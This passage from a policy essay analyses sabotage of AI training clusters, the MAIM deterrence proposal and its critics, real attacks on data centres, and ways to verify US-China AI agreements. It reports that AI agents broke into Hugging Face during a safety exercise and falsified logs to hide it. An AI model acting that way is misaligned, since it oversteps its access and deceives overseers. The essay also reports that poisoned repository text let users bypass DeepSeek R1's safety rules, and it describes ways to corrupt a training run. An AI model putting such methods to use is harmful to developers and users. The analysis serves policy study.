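Harris and Harris make the strongest case that clusters are easier targets than Natanz. In November 2024 they toured a large data centre with former special forces soldiers, who described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion facility. The head of security there estimated that repairs would take "A year? Six months at least." The brothers also told Perrigo about an actual attack on one component of a similar site, which failed but could have put it out of action for months. If these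 accounts are right, an attacker could cause a long delay with very little of the knowledge Stuxnet required.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because the report withholds the method and the component, for good reason, and names neither the sites nor most of its sources. According to the report, simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive version of the attack, and the government could shorten the wait for parts. OpenAI told Perrigo that the report's claims about weaknesses in the company's security appeared outdated. Banerjee and Aarne think companies protect themselves well against outages, because every hour offline costs them money. But a company that prepares for breakdowns may buy spares for the parts that fail often and not for a transformer, which rarely fails.

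The best counterargument is that a model is a file, so a company can keep copies of its checkpoints in another city and still have the model if an attacker destroys the cluster. The company could then continue training at another site if it had enough chips there and was willing to interrupt other work. Iran had no such option with a broken cascade. Moving would still take time, as the slow first start on Lablup's 60 servers suggests.

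For a covert attacker, crashing a training run is therefore much less useful than breaking centrifuges was. Damaging the power or cooling could delay work by months, but the owner would notice at once and could look for whoever did it. Corrupting the model is the closest equivalent to what happened at Natanz. It requires similar patience and inside knowledge. A company that runs frequent independent tests and keeps old checkpoints could also limit the loss to days.

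But all the recovery figures come from accidents. The formula for spacing checkpoints assumes that failures happen at random, and spare servers help because only a few machines usually fail together. A saboteur can choose the worst moment, damage several things at once and come back after the repair. Meta's system for 100,000 chips loses three minutes to an ordinary failure, but it would lose much more time if an attacker also reached the checkpoints.

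## Sabotage as a deterrent between AI powers, 2025 to 2026

Covert sabotage of a training cluster might delay its owner by only days, yet a prominent proposal for keeping the peace between AI powers relies partly on it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that a state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this expectation could deter all of them from trying. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares training data.

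Hendrycks and colleagues write about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that alone had it might find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons, and a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Either outcome would threaten the other powers' survival, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect those powers to act before it happens. They also think the other powers could interfere, because the largest data centres are easy to find and hard to protect.

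"Superintelligence Strategy" ranks a state's options against a rival's AI project from mild to severe. The state begins by spying on the project. It can then sabotage the project covertly, for example by using insiders or hackers to degrade the training so that the finished model performs poorly. The paper compares this step to Stuxnet. If covert sabotage fails, the state can move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and in an extreme case to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the rival a chance to stop.

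MAIM is partly a forecast that states will behave this way whether or not anyone plans it. It is also a recommendation that states make the situation safer by discussing which AI projects they would not tolerate, building data centres away from cities, and not protecting their projects so heavily that rivals could not stop them.

### What the argument takes from Natanz

The comparison with Stuxnet supports MAIM only if a rival can get into an AI project, damage it and delay it long enough to matter. At Natanz the attackers got in and broke about 1,000 centrifuges. Estimates of the delay range from nothing to two years.

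The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants a halt to the most advanced AI development, takes Stuxnet as a warning that sabotage may do only limited damage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Chips in a large AI project may be of several types and belong to several organisations, so MIRI expects the owners to notice an attack and cut the power before it spreads to most of the chips. But the attackers at Natanz held back to avoid discovery, so the 11 percent is better evidence of how much an attacker can destroy while staying hidden than of how much such code can destroy in total.

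A short delay could matter more in AI than it did in enrichment. In 2025 analysts commonly put China about six months behind the United States, so sabotage that delayed American work by six months could have erased the lead. But both countries could then go on racing from level positions.

Natanz is weaker evidence that sabotage deters anyone. Nobody threatened Iran with Stuxnet, and Iran kept building centrifuges after learning of it. In September 2025, three months after American bombers struck Iran's plants, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, likened MAIM to America's continuing effort to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison fairly describes how one state can keep interfering with another's project, but the United States resorted to bombing because earlier sabotage and threats had not persuaded Iran to stop.

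### Whether a rival would back down

The best-known criticism of MAIM is *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, who both work on AI policy. They compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim usually knows who launched it, and enough of the victim's weapons would survive to destroy the attacker. AI, by contrast, advances gradually, so a rival would struggle to decide which advance justified sabotage. The rival also couldn't be sure that sabotage would work, since a company can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere.

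Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this holds MAIM to the wrong standard. Under MAIM, a state interferes before its rival can finish, so unlike a state that threatens nuclear revenge, it doesn't need an arsenal that can survive an attack. They also propose a line that rivals should not cross, which they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop the next generation of AI with no people involved. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it.

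This answers the point about revenge but not the doubt about whether sabotage would work. Suppose that winning the race is worth G to a state, that a failed attempt costs it C, and that sabotage defeats the project with probability q. The state still gains by racing if

(1 − q)G > qC, or q < G/(G + C)

If a state values winning at 50 times what it would lose in a failed attempt, sabotage has to succeed more than 98 percent of the time to deter it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the prize as something close to world domination, and a prize that large makes a state harder to deter.

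A state may also lose little by trying and failing. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, who argue that a state loses its programme whether rivals sabotage it or it gives in and stops. On that view, the state might as well continue and hope to succeed. MIRI thinks the attackers would then have to threaten punishment beyond the AI project, which is much more likely to start a war. MIRI acknowledges that a high chance of failure might still deter a cautious government, even if the expected gain from continuing outweighed the expected loss.

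Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that won't stop. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose safer methods if rivals reserved their threats for the most dangerous ones. Fortifying its project and refusing to negotiate would also reveal its intentions to the others. These benefits are real, but they come from slowing and exposing a rival, which might still finish its project.

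A state considering sabotage can also be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war. If American leaders expected this, they would have little reason to slow down.

MIRI also offers informal evidence from war games about advanced AI. Players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued development at a slower pace. The writer had seen only a few games, but none in which even unlimited hacking or physical strikes stopped development.

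### Knowing when to act

A state able to stop a rival's AI project must also recognise when to act, and the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it could. His paper *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes two possible errors. American intelligence might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, leading the United States to attack needlessly. Or it might miss a new training method, and the United States would not act until China had won.

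Spies can watch chips and data centres fairly easily, but Arnold thinks better algorithms could matter as much. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because it needed far less computing power than they expected. Many companies work on better algorithms at many sites. If one made a sudden breakthrough, a foreign government might have only days to find out, understand it and respond.

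Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this but say that any race to superintelligence would have the same problems, with or without MAIM. They are right about the danger that a frightened state will attack by mistake. But a state that thinks its rivals can't see what it is doing would have little fear of sabotage, so MAIM would do little to deter it.

Inspections could help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening targets it can already see, such as every large data centre, but this would also threaten a great deal of harmless work.

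Iran's enrichment was easier to judge than AI development is, because inspectors could weigh the uranium and anyone with the figures could estimate how long a bomb would take. Even so, intelligence agencies disagreed about whether Iran was still working on the weapon itself. Outsiders can measure much less about a half-finished AI model, and even its developers can't reliably predict what it will be able to do.

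### A threat that has to stay hidden

Covert sabotage works for as long as the victim doesn't notice it, which conflicts with deterrence, because a threat can only influence someone who knows about it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states' readiness to sabotage each other to be "common knowledge", but they also see an advantage in cyberattacks that leave few signs.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack. A company that found its training run corrupted might well become more cautious without learning who was responsible, but it would have to know that the corruption was deliberate. If its engineers thought their own method had failed, they would try another, as the weapons designers targeted by fast16 may have done. The sabotage would then delay the project without deterring anyone.

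A state could prove that it has a way into a rival's systems by showing it to the rival, but the rival would then close it. If the state kept the method secret and only claimed to have one, the rival might think it was bluffing. The state could also reveal a past operation. Stuxnet's discovery had roughly this effect, since everyone learned what its makers could do. Iran responded by looking harder for sabotage.

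Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague threats can work, citing American statements that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They note that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, but there could be other reasons for that. The example also relies on nuclear weapons, which everyone knows the United States has and which work just as well after it has displayed them. Missiles aimed at a data centre share this advantage, unlike a secret flaw in training software. A government that wants its threat believed therefore has a reason to rely on the more violent methods, which MAIM was supposed to make a last resort.

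Large clusters also break down several times a day from ordinary faults. A government that expects sabotage may mistake one of these failures for an attack, and could then retaliate.

### Deterrence or a race

MAIM's critics also have to say what they would do instead, and one alternative is to race. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, compare the two. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches people across all kinds of intellectual work.) They describe a race between two states with a simple game, in which only the order of the scores matters:

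| | Supporters of racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Racing while the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Holding back while the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, a state scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the top score, partly because a rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. A state that trusts its rival to hold back then gains nothing by racing, but one that expects its rival to race still scores higher by racing too.

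They think deterrence deserves further study, mainly because it could give safety researchers more time. They doubt that it could stop AI permanently, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let a state train dangerous models without a huge data centre. If companies also learned to keep out hackers and disloyal staff, states could threaten data centres only with missiles, and one mistaken belief about what a data centre was doing could lead to nuclear war. Racing also raises the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say whether it does so more than deterrence. They prefer international agreements to both.

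In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI ask whether states could keep sabotaging each other for years. They suggest that each attack might teach the victim to block one more method until none remained. AI projects would also need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in a rival government. To make the arrangement more stable, they consider having states dismantle data centres, so that a secret project would take longer to become dangerous.

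Iran's experience suggests that attackers turn to more violent methods rather than run out of them. The attacks on Iran moved from code to explosives in 2020 and to bombs in 2025. Each of those steps would be far more dangerous between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons.

### What bombing data centres would achieve

A 2026 model estimates how much time an attacker could gain by destroying a rival's AI chips and the factories that make them. It sets the amount of computing power needed to train a superintelligence, then calculates how long an attack would delay the United States or China in reaching it. The inputs include a forecast of world chip supply, data on how chips are spread among data centres, and an estimate of how fast better algorithms reduce the number of chips required. In the model, China's share of the world's AI computing power starts at about 14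 percent and falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack.

Destroying between 50 and 90 percent of a country's chips in a single attack causes surprisingly little delay, provided that the country keeps building. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a country's stock of chips doubles every year and an attack destroys 90 percent of it, while new chips keep arriving on schedule. After t years, the country has

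2ᵗ − 0.9

times the stock it had before the attack. It would have doubled its original stock in one year and now needs about 18 months, a delay of six months. If it needs eight times its original stock, the delay is less than two months, because by then most of its chips are ones that didn't exist when the bombs fell.

The model covers several kinds of attack:

| Attack | Result in the model |
|---|---|
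| The largest data centres, once | Little delay, because new chips soon replace the lost ones |
| Chip factories only | Almost ten times the maximum delay, but much less if the attack comes late |
| Data centres and factories together | A similar maximum delay, which holds up better in a late attack |
| Both, followed by the destruction of 90 percent of new chips every month | The longest delay |

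None of these attacks would delay superintelligence by more than three years if carried out in the final year of development. Earlier attacks could delay it longer, and the overall range is roughly one to five years. But, as in Arnold's problem, an attacker who strikes early has the least evidence that the rival's project is dangerous.

The victim can also recover some of the lost time. In one version of the model, the government takes 90 percent of the surviving chips and gives them to its leading AI company, which stops serving customers and uses them all for research. This nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centres and factories. After an attack on factories alone, the leading company could have more computing power than it would otherwise have had.

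An attacker would have to hit several dozen sites inside a nuclear-armed country. This would be especially hard for China, which would have more targets to hit, farther from home, and would damage the supply of foreign chips it also depends on.

The results depend on uncertain forecasts and on the assumption that the victim keeps spending as planned. Investors might refuse to pay for new data centres that an enemy was likely to bomb, which would lengthen the delay. The model also covers only physical destruction. It does not estimate how much time a state could gain by quietly corrupting a rival's training runs, the method that most resembles Stuxnet. The model's author thinks nobody yet knows how well the milder steps would work.

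### Data centres under attack

When the critics wrote in 2025, there was not much evidence about physical attacks on data centres. That September, War on the Rocks' *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* rated the risk high "despite the lack of precedent". Hackers, however, had already done serious damage. In April 2024, Ukrainian hackers reportedly destroyed 300 terabytes of data at a Russian data centre that served the oil, aerospace and telecommunications industries.

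In March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. To Vima's *Γιατί το Ιράν στοχοποιεί τα data centers των χωρών του Κόλπου;* (2026) calls this the first recorded case of a state deliberately targeting data centres. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said the sites supported American military and intelligence networks. According to UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, the United States and Israel attacked data centres in Tehran linked to the Guards at about the same time, so it is unclear which attacks came first.

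The Amazon buildings had guards and fences but little protection from the air. Governments in the region prioritized defending oil refineries and desalination plants, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*. The strikes damaged equipment, interrupted the power supply and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage.

Some losses were permanent or nearly so. According to Mint's *Decoded*, Amazon said six months later that it was still "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the sites. Most customers had resumed work in other regions using backups or data they could still copy. An AI company that kept its only checkpoints in such a building might lose the model.

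In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, reportedly in retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian facilities. The strikes disrupted email, payments and navigation. Ukraine later hit another data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building.

These attacks show that drones can disable a data centre for months. They are much weaker evidence for MAIM, because all the attackers were already at war and none is known to have acted out of fear of a rival's superintelligence. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney could say that governments considered missile strikes on data centres unacceptable. That is less true now. Hendrycks and Khoja had expected opinion to change, but they thought fear of superintelligence would be the cause. A Chinese attack on an American data centre in peacetime would still be far more drastic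 than these wartime attacks.

The attack on Yandex may come closest to delaying a country's AI development. The three sites housed supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, which sanctions make hard for Russia to replace. In the 2026 model, bombing data centres causes little delay because new chips keep arriving, but Russia can't count on a steady supply. Mint reports that the long-term effect on Russian AI is still uncertain.

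## Guarding AI clusters against spies, and the effect on verification

Governments and AI companies guard training clusters mainly against theft. That makes commercial sense, because a rival who copies a finished model gets for almost nothing what its owner spent months and a lot of money to make. But a rival who only wants to slow the owner down doesn't need to copy the model, and many of the precautions against copying would not hinder them.

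### Theft, sabotage or something else

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect the weights, or parameters, of unreleased models from both unauthorised copying and unauthorised changes. The developers choose the methods.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended keeping products from foreign adversaries out of the power and telecommunications systems that AI development relies on. For power equipment, the main worry is presumably sabotage, since it would be hard to copy a model through an electrical transformer.

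In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter security for its most capable model, which it said was meant to make the weights harder to steal. It limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights and required two people to approve access. It did not claim that these measures would stop a government that specifically targeted the company.

The American rules of 16 November 2026 serve yet another purpose. They restrict remote access to advanced chips and targeted Chinese companies that were renting chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their own models, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned at about the same time over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy.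 The affair led Washington to examine chip exports more closely, which has little to do with who can get inside an American cluster.

Specialists take sabotage more seriously than these measures suggest. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 people from industry, government and research to rank what would do most for AI security. A national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first. However, none of the other nine items in the top ten mentions sabotage in its description, and two of them are hardware for protecting weights. The study lists vetting staff for access to sensitive AI work as something still to be built, but not in the top ten. Some of the paper's writers work for Irregular, a company that tests AI companies' security, and they disclose that their recommendations could bring it business.

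RAND has worked out who might steal a model and how to defend against them, but nobody has done the same for tampering. Banerjee and Aarne suggest this is why tampering gets less attention than theft. They want NIST to write voluntary guidance, and teams from the American intelligence agencies to test AI companies by trying to break in.

### Chinese chips for Chinese clusters

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market, and asked it to explain the risk that hidden functions could track the chip or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions. A remote shutdown would be sabotage, so in this case, at least, a government named sabotage as a danger. That November Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and to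 remove foreign ones from projects less than 30 percent complete.

Beijing has other reasons to want this. American rules prevent China from buying the best foreign chips, and a guaranteed market helps Chinese manufacturers. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on the "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. Bessent, who was defending American export policy, said China was trying to build its own chips and was probably many years behind.

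Iran still had Siemens controllers to protect nine years after Stuxnet. China has a much larger electronics industry and could go further in replacing foreign hardware. If it used only its own chips, a foreign chip maker, or a government pressuring one, could no longer plant anything in them. Attackers would still have other ways in, such as software. Chinese laboratories commonly train models with open-source software that American companies did much to develop, and fast16 showed that an attacker can falsify a calculation through software alone, even when the hardware is sound.

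Weaker chips also create a problem that Iran didn't face. If a domestic chip does half the work of a foreign one, the cluster needs twice as many chips. Even if the domestic chips are just as reliable, the cluster will have about twice as many failures, so engineers looking for sabotage would have more ordinary faults to sort through.

### Which defence stops what

| Defence | Theft of the model | Corrupted training | Damaged power or cooling |
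|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the weights | Strong | Weak | None |
| Limiting how fast data can leave | Strong for large files | None | None |
| Vetting staff and contractors | Some | Some | Some, if it covers building contractors |
| Tamper-proof records of who changed what | Helps to trace a thief | Helps to date the damage | Only if the building's controls are included |
| Repeating calculations independently | None | Strong | None |
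| Keeping clean checkpoints | None | Limits the loss | Lets work resume elsewhere |
| Spare transformers and separate instruments | None | None | Strong |

Encryption doesn't protect a model's weights while a chip is using them, because the chip ordinarily has to decrypt numbers before computing with them. Confidential computing, fourth on Gekker and colleagues' list, closes much of this gap by decrypting the weights only inside a sealed-off area that even the data centre's administrators can't read. The hardware can also check that it is running an approved program, which would stop some tampering. This check doesn't show whether the approved program or the training data was sound.

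Data is the easiest way around all these measures. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and that DeepSeek then trained R1 on it, which let users get past the model's safety rules.

Vetting covers more of the table than any other measure, but it covers no part of it well. The Dutch engineer at Natanz would have been hard to catch this way, because his employer, trade and family ties to Iran were all real. Vetting would also have missed the contractors who later carried Stuxnet on their laptops without knowing it.

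The best defense against corrupted calculations is to repeat some of them. The company can pick a small share of training steps at random and rerun them on separate machines with clean software. Rerunning one percent of the steps adds about one percent to the computing time.

Spare transformers are harder to justify commercially, and Gekker and colleagues argue for public money in such cases.

Overall, these precautions look less burdensome than Iran's. Iran had no trustworthy second cascade to check the first against, and sanctions kept it from buying directly from manufacturers. AI companies can get considerable protection by using spare computing time and storage. Their greater risk is probably in hiring. American laboratories recruit from all over the world, including China, and if vetting turned into suspicion of anyone born abroad, they could lose researchers whom hardware couldn't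 replace. Iran's losses of this kind are too poorly documented to compare numerically.

### Checking a rival's cluster

Better security makes an AI agreement harder to verify, because it keeps out the spies a rival government might otherwise have used to reassure itself. If that government breaks into a cluster anyway and is caught, the owner may mistake the spying for sabotage. Inspectors are the alternative, but Coe and Vaynman's reasoning implies that a host will resist them if what they learn could help an attack. Barnett and Scher leave open how states that threaten each other's AI projects could move to a verified agreement, but suggest credible promises of non-aggression or a share in the benefits as possible ways.

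Some proposals try to limit what a monitor can learn or touch. Scher and Thiergart review many of them in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They think compliance with an agreement could be verified soon if governments wanted it badly enough, but concede that most of the methods need years of development.

Satellite images show a data centre's buildings, cooling plant and electrical substation. An attacker with satellites can see these too, so the host gives away little by allowing this kind of monitoring. But the images don't show how many AI chips are inside or what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart would track the chips themselves, starting at the few factories that make them. They expect this to be more reliable than looking for secret data centres, especially since several smaller sites can share one training run.

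A chip could also report its own location. Servers in known places send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no further away than

d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light and t the time between message and reply. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. That can help to show that a chip has not been moved to another continent, and it is far too vague to aim a missile by. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, however, and someone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. The method also leaves open what the chip is computing.

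**Sealed one-way measurement.** A monitor could put a sealed meter on the cluster's power supply and connect it to the outside by a one-way link, such as an optical fibre with a light source at the cluster's end and only a detector at the other. Readings can come out, but nobody outside can send commands in, so an intruder couldn't use the link to get into the cluster.

The readings could still help a saboteur. Power use may fall when a cluster stops to save a checkpoint or restart after a fault, so a saboteur could use a detailed record to work out when an interruption would do the most damage. The host could ask for daily averages, published late, but an honest monitor would also learn less from them. Scher and Thiergart already doubt that power readings can separate training from other work when a state is trying to disguise it. They think it might become feasible if the monitors had brief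 access to the code, which would give them labelled examples to compare with the readings. A host afraid of sabotage would probably find code access harder to accept than the meter.

A one-way link also doesn't protect the host from a meter that was rigged before it arrived. Stuxnet needed no orders from outside once it was in Natanz. The host would want to take the meter apart, as Iran was allowed to do with a sample of the IAEA's cameras after the attack on Karaj. But a sample might differ from the meter that is installed. To reduce this risk, the inspectors could bring ten supposedly identical meters, and the host could pick one at random to install and dismantle the other nine. If only one is rigged, it has a one in ten chance of being installed, and if two or more are rigged, the host will open at least one of them. This works only if the host's engineers can recognise tampering.

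Training needs far more traffic between chips than answering users' questions does, so a monitor could limit training by dividing a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the code. It would reveal the network's layout, which is useful to an attacker, but nothing about the model. Checking that the limits stayed in place would require regular physical access to the equipment on which the whole cluster depends. Training jobs small enough to fit inside one group would go unnoticed.

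**Rerunning samples of the work.** The host keeps a register of what its chips did. The monitor picks entries at random, and a data centre that both sides trust repeats those pieces of work to see whether the results match. If a share f of the entries is false and the monitor checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one percent of the entries were false, 300 checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. The host would have to hand over only those 300 pieces of work, and the monitor would never touch the cluster.

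The register also has to account for nearly all the chips' time. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the monitor can verify 95 percent of them, the remaining 3.6 million are equivalent to 5,000 chips running all month. Scher and Thiergart mention 5,000 chips as the sort of number that could be combined with others in a large covert run, so even verifying 95 percent might not be enough. The register also doesn't cover chips that the host never declared.

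Unlike the other methods, rerunning would help the host catch corruption of the kind fast16 caused, as long as the attacker had not also reached the trusted data centre. But rerunning part of the training requires the program, the data and a copy of the model, so a spy in the trusted data centre would learn which software the host uses and what its engineers regard as a normal result. That is much of what a saboteur would need to know, and both governments would have a strong reason to put a spy there. Scher and Thiergart call shared infrastructure of this sort "a tall order". Confidential computing could help by running only code that both sides had approved, but Scher and Thiergart warn that today's chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

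The most ambitious design attaches a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could record what is in the chip's memory, compare that with the work the host declared, and control which other chips it may connect to. It might do this without revealing any of the model's secrets. Scher and Thiergart believe one version could be designed and tested in under two years, then added to chips already in use.

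This may be the worst design for a host that fears sabotage. The processor can cut a chip off from its neighbours, and in one version its casing destroys the chip if it detects tampering. A rival who found a way to trigger that mechanism could damage a cluster as Stuxnet damaged a cascade, but faster and without needing to know anything about the plant. China has already objected to a remote shutdown that Nvidia says doesn't exist, so it is unlikely to welcome a treaty that requires a similar mechanism.

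Scher and Thiergart also recommend staff interviews and whistleblower protection, which have worked in other fields. These need no equipment, but a foreign official who asks to speak to an engineer in private looks much like a recruiter for an intelligence service. Iran complained that foreign intelligence services approached its nuclear experts when they travelled.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

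The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to talk about AI safety. In July, former American officials defended the talks, arguing that they would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. A Chinese official who read that might understandably see the talks as another way to collect intelligence.

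On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other of AI incidents, and both governments announced it five or six days later. The two sides will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for incidents, according to the two brief texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Neither text mentions spying or sabotage. Bessent's proposal did not include chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

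China's commerce ministry said the first US-China dialogue on AI was part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Neither runs an intelligence service, and trade talks are an unlikely place to discuss what such services do in the other country's data centres.

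Before the summit, Bessent had described the risks as out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab 48. That description leaves out the attacks MAIM is about, which states would carry out. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that by 17 November the two governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

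Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions made with AI, and that the spying allegations around Nvidia had not come up. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains the military agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither side has explained how anyone would monitor it. 聯合新聞網 reported that the next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. No public account of it seems to have appeared by early December.

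So, on the public record, the dialogue has dealt with neither problem. The channel might still be useful for an incident that looks like sabotage but isn't. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. This has become a realistic worry, since nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. If agents like these got into a Chinese training cluster, Beijing would have trouble telling them from an NSA operation, and a prompt call from Washington could matter a great deal.

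To be believed, the caller would have to explain what the agents had done and how they got in. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects such sensitive information. The victim would have to admit which of its defences had failed. A government whose saboteurs had been caught could also use the channel to falsely blame a runaway agent.
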